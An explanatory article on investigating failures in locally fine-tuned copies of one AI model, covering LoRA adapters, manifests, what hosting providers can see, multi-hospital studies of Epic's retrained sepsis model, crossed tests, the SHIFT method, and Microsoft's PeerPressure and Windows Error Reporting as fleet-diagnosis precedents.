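# Finding out which locally adapted copy of an AI model misbehaved, and why

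## How one released model becomes many different copies

AI developers commonly release one model to many organisations, many of which then change it. For example, a hospital trains it further on its own patients' data, a bank adds instructions, and a software company connects it to an internal database. The resulting systems share a name but respond differently to the same input. When one of them causes harm, an investigator can't tell from the product name alone which version was running.

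The released model is the parent model. Each deployed instance, with its own weights, settings and surrounding software, is a copy, and the customer, hospital, device or company where it runs is a site. All copies of one parent form a fleet, such as the versions of a sepsis-prediction model that hundreds of hospitals have each retrained. Local adaptation is any change made for one site, whether to the weights or only to the settings.

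### The parts of a copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A running copy also has several other parts, and a change to any of them can change its behaviour.

A tokenizer cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number, so that a language model can process it. A prompt template puts fixed markers around the instructions and the user's message so that the model can distinguish them. If a site's template differs from the one used in training, the model receives input in an unfamiliar format, and its answers can get worse even though its weights haven't changed. The serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model, sets the precision of the arithmetic and how much randomness goes into choosing each next piece of text. System instructions are the text that a site places before every conversation.

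Models that score cases need two more parts. An input mapping connects the fields in a site's database to the model's inputs. Suppose a developer trained a model on blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre. A British hospital records millimoles per litre, so its mapping has to multiply by about 18. Without that step, a dangerously high reading of 20 reaches the model as 20 instead of 360, and on the model's scale 20 is dangerously low. A decision threshold then turns the score into an action. A patient who scores 0.55 sets off an alert at a site with a threshold of 0.5, but not at one with a threshold of 0.6.

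Investigators can easily blame the weights for faults in these outer parts. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen kinds of failure in applications built on language models into three groups. Only reasoning failures start inside the model. The other two groups come from the input and context, and from the tools and software around the model. The paper also cites studies in which a new model version or changed inference settings broke previously stable behaviour. A taxonomy like this cannot show how often the outer parts are at fault, but it is a good reason to check them first.

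A tuned model's name does not always identify one set of weights, even where the host keeps careful versions. On Google's platform, the name can end in a version number. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* explains that the platform uses the default version when a customer leaves the number out. Two tuning jobs that start from the same name with no version number can therefore start from different weights, if somebody changed the default in between.

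### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning trains a released model, the parent, further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the site ends up with a complete new set as large as the parent's. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that takes fewer computing resources, freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter.

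Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the person running the training chooses. Training adjusts only B and A. If d and k are both 4,096, W holds 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, so the adapter adds 131,072 trainable numbers for that matrix, or about 0.8% of the original. The small share does not mean a small effect, since the product BA can alter every entry of W.

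A site needs little data or storage to make a unique copy of a model. On iPhones and Macs, many apps can share one parent model, which has about 3 billion parameters according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). An app's own adapter takes up about 160 megabytes, and Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and 5,000 or more for a complex one. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.

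Providers differ on how much quality is lost with the cheaper method. Google Cloud offers both methods and says in *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* that full fine-tuning has the higher potential quality. Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service trains only LoRA adapters, says they perform as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses. Both companies are describing their own products.

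For an investigator, the more useful difference is that an adapter can be removed. Running the same input through the parent with and without the adapter directly tests whether the local training matters to the failure. A fully fine-tuned copy has no removable part, so the investigator needs the parent's weights for comparison. Sites can also merge an adapter by computing W' once and storing only the result. The merged file looks like a fully fine-tuned model, but subtracting W from W' recovers BA up to rounding.

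### Change over time and difference between sites

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) distinguish two kinds of variation in medical systems that keep learning after a hospital installs them. Diachronic evolution is change in a system over time, and synchronic variation is difference between copies at different sites at the same moment. They argue that the literature had concentrated on diachronic evolution, mostly as a puzzle about how regulators can approve a product that keeps changing, and had underrated synchronic variation.

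Hatherley and Sparrow explain that each copy learns from different data because hospitals differ in their patients, data collection policies and staff habits. Even small differences in data can have large effects on what a system learns. Eventually the same patient record will probably produce different outputs at two hospitals. One copy may improve while another stops improving at a mediocre solution, and any copy may abruptly lose something it had learned. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that regulators would have to monitor every copy as well as the product, which is expensive. They add that the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one will fail badly enough to discredit the rest.

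Manufacturers could in some cases keep the copies identical by training them all on a common pool of experience through federated learning, in which sites train locally and share the results of training but not the data. This might also help the model to generalise, but it can reduce local accuracy. Hatherley and Sparrow quote an earlier paper by Futoma and colleagues, who warned that demanding general rules often means giving up strong results at one site for "mediocre or poor performance at many sites". A single model for everyone can be suboptimal for every group, or work best only for the largest one. Minority patients, whom the original training data often under-represent, may gain the most from a locally trained copy, but they may also lose the most if their hospital's copy performs badly.

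This is an ethical argument, not one based on measurements of how much real copies differ. But it explains why differing copies are likely to persist, since customers often want the same variation that makes failures hard to trace. Federated learning would not entirely remove that variation. Hospitals may have to process their data before sharing it, and Hatherley and Sparrow point out that the extra code for this can also make the copies differ.

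### Three questions and the records that answer them

Investigators have to establish which copy acted, how it differs from the other copies, and which of those differences caused the failure. Each question needs different evidence, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to the next. For example, finding that one hospital's copy has an unusual adapter does not show that the adapter caused the failure.

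Software engineers have long faced the first two questions with ordinary programs, and two terms from configuration management are useful here. A baseline is a recorded, approved version against which engineers compare later changes. A manifest lists everything that makes up a copy, with a version or a cryptographic hash for each part. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so two parties can check that they hold the same adapter without sending it to each other. Engineers can compare a copy with its own earlier baseline to find changes over time, and compare two sites' manifests from the same day to find differences between the sites.

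Google's record of a tuning job is a partial manifest. The customer's request specifies the base model, the storage location of the training data, the number of passes over the data, the adapter size and the learning rate. The finished job returns a model version and an endpoint, the address to which requests go. Intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots taken during training, get their own endpoints. The record is limited as evidence because it identifies the training file by its location, and someone may have replaced the file since. It also omits the customer's thresholds, input mapping and system instructions, which are in the customer's own software. OpenAI has moved more material into customers' software by setting 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the reusable prompts it stored for them and telling them to put the text in their application code.

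Answering the third question takes an experiment. Suppose two hospitals use the same parent model, but one misses patients that the other catches. Their manifests differ in the adapter, the glucose mapping and the threshold. The investigator takes a saved input from a missed patient, swaps in the other hospital's parts one at a time, and checks whether the alert appears. Parts can interact, however. Staff who noticed too few alerts may have lowered the threshold to make up for a faulty mapping, and correcting only the mapping would then cause many false alarms. Testing every combination takes eight runs for three differences and 1,024 for ten. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Vinay cites reports of divergence above 20 to 30% between repeated runs on multi-step reasoning tasks, so a single failure that disappears after a swap is weak evidence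 that the swapped part caused it. The investigator has to repeat each run and compare failure rates.

### What each party can see

All of this requires access, which depends on who runs the copy. Several services available in late 2026, described below, show the main arrangements. Legal duties to keep or share records apply in addition to these arrangements.

Google develops and hosts Gemini. On 20 November 2026, it made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The tuned copy runs on Google's servers, so Google receives the requests sent to it. Nine days earlier, Google had also released a label that lets companies reselling its models attach an anonymous user code to each request. Google can use the code to trace a policy violation to one end user and need not act against the whole project. The label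 does not describe the instructions or software that the reseller added.

Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers fine-tune models that other companies developed, which puts Amazon between the developer and the customer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announced in February 2026 that reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model learns from feedback on several possible responses to a prompt, had been extended to models with downloadable weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Qwen models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the developer of a model on Bedrock does not receive customers' prompts or outputs. How much Amazon keeps varies by model. It retains both prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and its staff may review them, but it retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. To replay a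 failure on a model for which Amazon retains nothing, customers depend on their own records, and AWS advises them to switch on a log of inputs and outputs for that purpose.

Microsoft similarly withholds customers' prompts, outputs and training data from OpenAI, whose models it hosts, and reserves each fine-tuned copy for the customer who made it. The customer cannot download that copy, so they cannot give its weights to an outside expert. When the service tests a fine-tuned copy for harmful responses, it logs only whether the copy is fit to deploy, so nobody can later use the log to learn what the test found. For some other developers' models, Microsoft may share the customer's contact details and volume of use with the developer.

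With Tinker, by contrast, Thinking Machines trains the adapter, and the customer can then download the weights and run them anywhere. After the download, neither Thinking Machines nor the developer of the parent model sees anything unless the customer shares it.

| Where the copy runs | What the parent model's developer can see | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Tuned weights, training settings and incoming requests | The customer: thresholds, input mapping, use of the output |
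| On a cloud company's servers | No prompts or outputs; sometimes contact details and volume of use | The cloud company and the customer |
| On the customer's machines, from downloaded weights | Nothing by default | The customer |
| On a device | Only the telemetry that the device sends back | The device's owner and the maker of the app |

Copies on devices raise a further difficulty because the model they adapt changes between versions. An Apple adapter fits only one version of the system model, and Apple told app makers to train a separate adapter for each version of its toolkit. One app could therefore have several different copies in use, depending on which operating system versions its users had installed. Apple has since dropped the scheme. A reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirmed that version 27 of its operating systems does not support adapters, so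 anyone who wants to reproduce an adapter's failure needs a device that still runs version 26.

Hosted copies disappear too. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning and will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned copies will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. It will retire the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Microsoft, which hosts the same version, listed 31 March 2027 as the end date for its customers' fine-tuned copies. If a company receives a complaint in early December 2026 about its OpenAI-hosted copy of that version, it has less than six weeks to rerun the copy, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

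## A sepsis model retrained at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and it is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. One of the most widely used scores comes from Epic Systems, which also makes those hospitals' patient-record software.

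### From one fixed model to many copies

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Every hospital that used the model had the same coefficients.

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collects lower figures from other researchers. The model reached 0.63 at the University of Michigan and ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals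 in another study. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the nine-hospital team found worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Those nine hospitals all used the same coefficients, so an investigator who finds that a retrained copy does worse at one hospital than at another can't assume that the retraining is to blame.

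Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021 and released it the following year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Healthcare Innovation reported that the developers of version 1 had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that staff had already recognised. Version 2 instead uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic suggested using data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, according to Patel and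 colleagues.

By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The number of distinct copies is probably closer to 95 than to 731, because an organisation can train one copy for all its hospitals.

### Local training at Mass General Brigham

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, retrained the model for its nine hospitals. Epic fixed the type of model, the list of inputs and the settings that control training. The local team then made the input mapping and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from January to May 2023. The team entered room air where the record of a patient's oxygen supply was blank, and left all other gaps for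 the model to handle.

A silent trial followed from March to August 2024. Every 15 minutes, the copy gave each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, which the system stored but did not show to clinicians. The team kept the copy unchanged throughout and found no drift in its weekly results. The copy reached an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters.

A silent trial gives an investigator a baseline that the alerts have not influenced. Once clinicians see alerts, they may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and the Sepsis-3 definition counts those orders as evidence of infection. A live copy can therefore look more accurate partly because staff respond to its alerts.

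Dutta and colleagues also compared the stored scores with two other definitions of sepsis that US hospitals use. This changed only which patients counted as having sepsis, while the weights, patients and scores stayed the same.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
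| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09. If one hospital audited its copy with SEP-1 and another used the Adult Sepsis Event, they could report very different accuracy for identical copies. Investigators should rule this out early, since they only need to recalculate accuracy from stored scores using the same definition.

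### Four health systems compared

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of version 2 across sites. It used Sepsis-3 everywhere, so differences in definition can't explain its results. It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The Michigan and Oregon data each came from one large academic hospital that takes complex cases, the Emory data from six academic and community hospitals, and the MetroHealth data from a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients.

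To compare the copies fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
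| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Median stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

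At these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. The score is not a probability, and the same score means different things in different copies of the model, so a hospital that adopted another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

### Separating how common sepsis is from how well the alert works

Positive predictive value is the figure that staff notice most, because it determines how many alerts are false. It depends on sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and the share of encounters with sepsis (p):

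PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, 10,000 encounters would include 410 with sepsis, and the alert would catch 60% of them, or 246. It would also go off falsely in 17% of the 9,590 encounters without sepsis, or 1,630. The positive predictive value is therefore 246 out of 1,876 alerts, or 0.13, as in the table.

At MetroHealth, only 180 of 10,000 encounters involve sepsis, and the alert catches 108 of them. A specificity of 0.96 produces 393 false alerts, so the positive predictive value is 108 out of 501, or 0.22. The published figure is 0.20. Rounding accounts for the difference, since a specificity of 0.956, which rounds to 0.96, would give 0.20.

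With Michigan's specificity and MetroHealth's lower rate of sepsis, the alert would still catch 108 cases but produce 1,669 false alerts, and its positive predictive value would fall to 0.06. The value would be 0.39 with MetroHealth's specificity and Michigan's higher rate of sepsis.

| | Sepsis in 4.1% of encounters | Sepsis in 1.8% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 0.83 | 0.13 (Michigan) | 0.06 |
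| Specificity 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.22 (MetroHealth) |

Sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth, which lowers the alert's positive predictive value there, but the alert's higher specificity more than offsets this. The two published values, 0.13 and 0.20, therefore understate how differently the alerts work at the two sites.

Part of the difference in specificity may come from the hospitals' patients rather than the copies. A patient with cancer and failing kidneys looks more like a sepsis case than a patient with a sprained ankle does, so a hospital with sicker patients will get more false alerts from any copy. The calculation removes the effect of how common sepsis is, but it doesn't separate the effect of the copy from the effect of the patients who don't have sepsis.

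### Testing the explanations

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between sites. One is that the model is better at spotting infections that began before patients came to hospital than infections that began there. The two sites with the lowest AUROC, Michigan and Oregon, had fewer cases that began in the emergency department. The pattern doesn't hold exactly, since Emory had the largest share of such cases but only the second-highest AUROC.

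The evidence from Mass General Brigham is stronger because one copy scored all the patients there. Dutta and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. This gap of 0.14 is wider than the 0.10 between Michigan and MetroHealth, although Wong and colleagues graded whole hospital stays rather than single scores. Differences between patients in different parts of a hospital can evidently produce a gap this large even when one copy scores them all.

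Another suggested reason is that the model does worse at hospitals that take complex cases. The Mass General Brigham data give this less support, at least when hospitals are compared by type. The AUROC was 0.88 at academic hospitals, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at critical access hospitals (small, rural-type hospitals). The type of visit mattered far more. The AUROC was 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department, but only 0.75 among those admitted from it. Short visits by fairly healthy people are easy for a model to rank as low risk, so a site with many of them gets a better overall result. The median stay of only 0.2 days, or about five hours, at Emory and MetroHealth fits this explanation well.

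Long stays can also lower a site's result, because when researchers grade a whole stay, one high score at any time is enough for a false alert. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so Michigan's patients had many more chances to trigger one. But when Wong and colleagues graded each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the gap remained, at 0.75 for Michigan and 0.86 for MetroHealth. The number of chances therefore can't be the main explanation.

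The last suggested reason concerns blood tests. Epic advises that scores from the first hour are unreliable if the patient has no complete blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. Michigan lost the largest share of its sepsis cases to this exclusion and had the lowest AUROC. But MetroHealth lost a larger share than Oregon or Emory and had the highest AUROC, so the exclusions don't explain the ranking by themselves. They still matter when investigating a single failure, because 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients had no reliable score before they became septic. When a copy misses such a patient, the investigator should check how fast the laboratory works before examining the weights.

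Four sites are too few to separate these explanations statistically, because Michigan and Oregon both had sicker patients, longer stays and more sepsis that began in hospital.

### What nobody measured

All four health systems fine-tuned the model, and none ran the unadapted parent alongside its own copy. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how the model performs without fine-tuning. Their study also cannot show how much the fine-tuning helped, or whether it harmed any site. An Epic spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, cited the study as independent validation of a model with local training "designed to address the site-level variability" of the older tools. The study does validate the product, but it did not test whether local training addresses that variability.

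The four sites kept version 1 running silently. On the same patients, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, while version 2's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Version 2 was better at every site, and its results were about twice as close together. This is indirect evidence that local training works, but Epic had also changed the type of model, the inputs and the definition of sepsis, and any of these changes could have had the same effect.

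The other evidence comes from Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston that ran the unadapted version 2 silently in 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 over 31,951 hospital stays. The parent had a higher AUROC at Tufts than the fine-tuned copies did at Michigan and Oregon, but Tufts' patients may have been easier to rank. Tufts also had no locally trained copy to compare it with, so its result doesn't settle the question either.

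The Tufts study also shows how much a setting outside the model can affect its performance. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours so that staff get fewer of them. When Tuttle and colleagues graded the scores hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62. It fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they simulated muting for eight hours after each alert. They think early false alerts silenced later, correct ones for the same patients. The manifest for each hospital's copy should therefore include its muting rule.

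### The crossed test

An experiment could separate the effect of the copy from the effect of the patients by running the parent model and each site's copy on every site's data. For the four health systems, this makes a table with five rows, one for each model, and four columns, one for each site's patients. Wong and colleagues filled in only four of the 20 cells, those for each copy on its own site's patients.

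All the results in a column come from the same patients, so differences between them come from the models. If Michigan's copy did worse than the others on Michigan's patients, its training would be the likely cause. If every model did badly on those patients, the cause would be the patients or the hospital's data. The difference between the parent's result and the local copy's in the same column is the gain or loss from local training.

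Hospitals could run the test without sharing patient records, by sending the copies to the data. It needs some care, though:

- The test patients must not include anyone from a copy's training data, or that copy will look too good.
- The records should come from a period without live alerts, because alerts change what clinicians do.
- Each visiting copy has to use the host's input mapping. If that mapping is faulty, the host's own copy may have learned to make up for the fault in training, and the visiting copies will look worse than they are.

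A full table for 95 organisations, each with its own copy, would have 9,120 cells. Investigating one complaint requires only a few of them: the suspect copy, the parent and one or two other copies on the suspect site's data, and the suspect copy on another site's data.

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a small version of this test, using models that detect a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, on chest X-rays. The X-rays came from Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. The researchers trained a model at one site, retrained it on 5,000 images from another, and tested it at both sites before and after retraining.

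| First trained at | Retrained at | AUROC at the new site | AUROC at the original site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

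Retraining raised the AUROC at the new site in all six cases, though the gain for the Stanford model at NIH was small enough to be chance. It lowered the AUROC at the original site every time, by 0.176 on average. For example, retraining the Beth Israel model at NIH raised its AUROC on NIH patients from 0.782 to 0.850 but lowered it on Beth Israel patients from 0.878 to 0.610. Comparing the two versions at only one site would have given a misleading answer about which was better at the other.

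The loss does no harm as long as each hospital keeps its own copy, but it becomes dangerous if a developer sends one site's retrained copy to everyone or a hospital installs the wrong copy by mistake. Wu and colleagues updated all the weights for a fixed number of steps and did not adjust the training settings, so gentler retraining might have preserved more of the original skill. The study is from 2024 and used X-ray models, so its figures should not be applied to sepsis scores.

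### Finding the patients and the input behind a loss

A crossed test may show that a copy does worse on one site's patients without showing which patients or why. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a method for this, called SHIFT. It compares one model's errors in two places, a source and a target, and starts by splitting the change in average error into two parts:

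E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the error on one patient, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the source's and the target's patients. Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for patients with given characteristics at the source and at the target. The part in brackets, the covariate shift, is the change that comes from having different patients. The last part, the outcome shift, is the change that remains among patients with the same model inputs.

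Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones at hospital A, where half the patients are old. Its average error is 20%. At hospital B, three-quarters are old, which alone would raise the average to 25%. But the model also makes errors on 40% of old patients there, so the real average is 32.5%. Of the 12.5-point rise, 5 points come from the covariate shift and 7.5 from the outcome shift.

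Averages like these can hide a large drop in performance in a small group. SHIFT searches for any subgroup, above a user-set minimum size, in which either kind of shift raises the error by more than a chosen tolerance. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test whether the drop there is real. If it is, SHIFT checks whether a change in a single input, or in a small set of inputs, could explain it.

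Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, where its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a subgroup making up 41.8% of the new patients. For both kinds of shift, the most likely cause was the patient's number of emergency department visits. When the same input is implicated in both, it may mean something different at the new hospital, so the researchers checked how this number was extracted from each hospital's records and found that the methods differed. After they corrected the extraction, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. The apparent difference between patients had come from a fault in the input mapping, so retraining the model would have been the wrong repair.

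Retraining a model on everyone can also make it worse for a subgroup while its average performance improves. In another trial, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it on everyone raised its overall AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730, while an update limited to the subgroup and inputs that SHIFT identified raised it to 0.748. In the subgroup that general retraining harmed most, the AUROC was 0.418 after general retraining, which is worse than chance, and 0.664 after the targeted update. That subgroup was small, and both figures are very uncertain.

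SHIFT can miss real problems. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each place, it detected a harmful outcome shift in only 56% of runs, though this was still far more often than the two older methods. SHIFT also lists inputs that the data can't rule out as explanations, so with a small dataset the list can include inputs that didn't contribute to the problem. Somebody still has to check how the hospital records each one, as Singh and colleagues did with the emergency visits.

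## Windows computers: finding a fault across a large fleet

A crossed test compares a few copies closely. In a fleet of hundreds, an investigator can also look for something that the failing copies share and the working ones lack. Microsoft built two systems on this idea for ordinary Windows computers, which start with much the same software and diverge as people install programs and change settings.

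### Comparing one computer's settings with everyone else's

Windows keeps most of its settings in a database called the Registry. A program can stop working when another program, a failed uninstallation or an administrator changes a single entry. The computers Microsoft sampled for its 2004 study averaged about 198,000 entries each, far too many to check by hand.

An earlier Microsoft tool, Strider, compared the broken computer with a healthy one, but the user had to find the healthy one. Wang, Platt and colleagues (2004), in *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure*, used many computers instead. Their system, PeerPressure, relies on the assumption that a program works on most machines, so the most common value of a setting is probably a good one. It has five steps:

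1. The user runs the failing program while a tracer records every Registry entry that the program reads. These entries are the suspects.
2. The software replaces user names and machine names with fixed words, so that it can match entries from different computers.
3. It looks up each suspect on a sample of other computers that have the same program.
4. It calculates the probability that each suspect is the cause, and ranks them.
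5. Starting at the top of the list, it replaces a suspect's value with the most common one, and the user checks whether the program now works. If not, the old value has to go back before the next attempt.

Blaming every unusual value would not work, because some entries differ on almost every computer, such as the last web address visited. The ranking formula therefore takes account of how much an entry normally varies:

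P(S|V) = (N + cn) / (N + cnt + cm(t − 1))

- P(S|V) is the probability that the entry is the cause (S, for "sick"), given its value V on the broken computer.
- N is the number of sample computers.
- m is the number of sample computers that have the same value as the broken one.
- c is the number of values the entry can take: those in the sample, plus one to stand for any value not in it.
- t is the number of suspects.
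- n sets how much evidence it takes to override the starting assumption that all values are equally common. Wang and colleagues used 1.

The formula combines three estimates using Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the values, each suspect has a 1/t chance of being the cause. A faulty entry could hold any of its c values, so it has a 1/c chance of holding the observed one. A healthy entry's chance of holding that value is (m + n)/(N + cn), which is close to the share of sample computers that have it. Without n, this last chance would be zero whenever no sample computer had the value, and the formula would give the suspect a 100% chance of being the cause, even with a sample of only five computers.

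Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with three suspects and five sample computers. Their formula gives these probabilities:

| Entry | Broken computer | Sample computers | m | c | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content type of .jpg files | image/jpeg | All image/jpeg | 5 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Content type of .htc files | Missing | All text/x-comp | 0 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Web address visited | yahoo | Five other addresses | 0 | 6 | 0.48 |

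No sample computer matches the broken one on either of the last two entries. The .htc entry ranks higher because all the sample computers have the same value for it. The probabilities don't add up to 1 because the formula treats each suspect separately.

To test PeerPressure, the researchers collected Registry snapshots from 87 computers and recreated 20 real faults whose causes they knew. The median fault had 1,171 suspect Registry entries. The true cause ranked first in 12 cases, though it tied with two other entries in one of them. In seven more cases it ranked between second and sixteenth. PeerPressure could not identify the cause of the remaining fault, because only two sample computers had the program and both had the same fault. The researchers had picked these 20 faults from 129 because they were easy to reproduce, so the success rate might be lower for harder ones.

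Even with random samples of only 50 computers, the cause ranked first in all 12 successful cases. PeerPressure did well largely because settings vary so little between computers. In the sample, 87% of Registry entries had the same value on every computer that had them. PeerPressure did worse when several sample computers had the same fault, and when the broken computer was heavily customised, since harmless changes could then look more unusual than the fault.

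Wang and colleagues also warn against sampling computers under the same automatic management. Likewise, if one reseller sets up 30 copies of an AI model from a single template, an error in the template will look like the normal value.

### Collecting crash reports from a billion computers

Windows Error Reporting starts with failures from many computers, about a billion by 2009, rather than with one broken computer as PeerPressure does. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, by Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, describes the system's first ten years.

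The system groups reports that probably have the same cause into "buckets". When a program crashes, the computer creates a label from the program's name and version, the component that crashed and the position of the crash in that component's code. Reports with the same label go into the same bucket. Microsoft's servers then refine the sorting with about 500 further rules. For example, some basic functions that copy memory are never the root cause of a crash, so the servers skip them and examine the code that called them.

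The computer first sends only the label. More than 90% of reports end there, because Microsoft already has enough data on that bucket. For the rest, the server requests a small extract of the computer's memory. A programmer can also ask for full memory contents, log files or settings from future crashes in the same bucket. By default the system tries to collect three memory extracts per bucket every 30 days, but one team gathered 100,000 for a single bucket to work out why its program kept freezing.

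A model developer could copy this arrangement. Each copy would send a short failure label, and the developer would request prompts or patient records only for a bucket under investigation, subject to the customer's consent and privacy rules.

Programmers use the counts to decide what to fix first, and sometimes to find a cause that isn't visible in any single report. Microsoft once received many crash reports that seemed to implicate a reputable part of Windows. But 96% of the affected computers had a particular driver from another company, and that company then found the bug in its code. The 96% figure was informative only because the driver was far less common among computers in all other reports. Counts can also show whether a repair worked. After the maker of a faulty processor issued a fix, daily reports fell to 20% of their peak within two days.

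During a malware outbreak in 2007, one computer sent 27,000 reports. One busy customer can similarly file most of the complaints about a fleet of models, so the number of affected copies is usually a better guide than the number of complaints.

### When reports land in the wrong bucket

Ideally, each bucket would hold all the reports of one fault and no others. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) explains the company's slang for the two ways this goes wrong. A "bucket bug" merges different faults, for example when one function handles every unexpected error and all of them are attributed to it. "Bucket spray" scatters one fault over many buckets, often because the label includes something that keeps changing, such as a timestamp. A fault that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can then produce tens of thousands of buckets with one report each, none large enough to attract attention.

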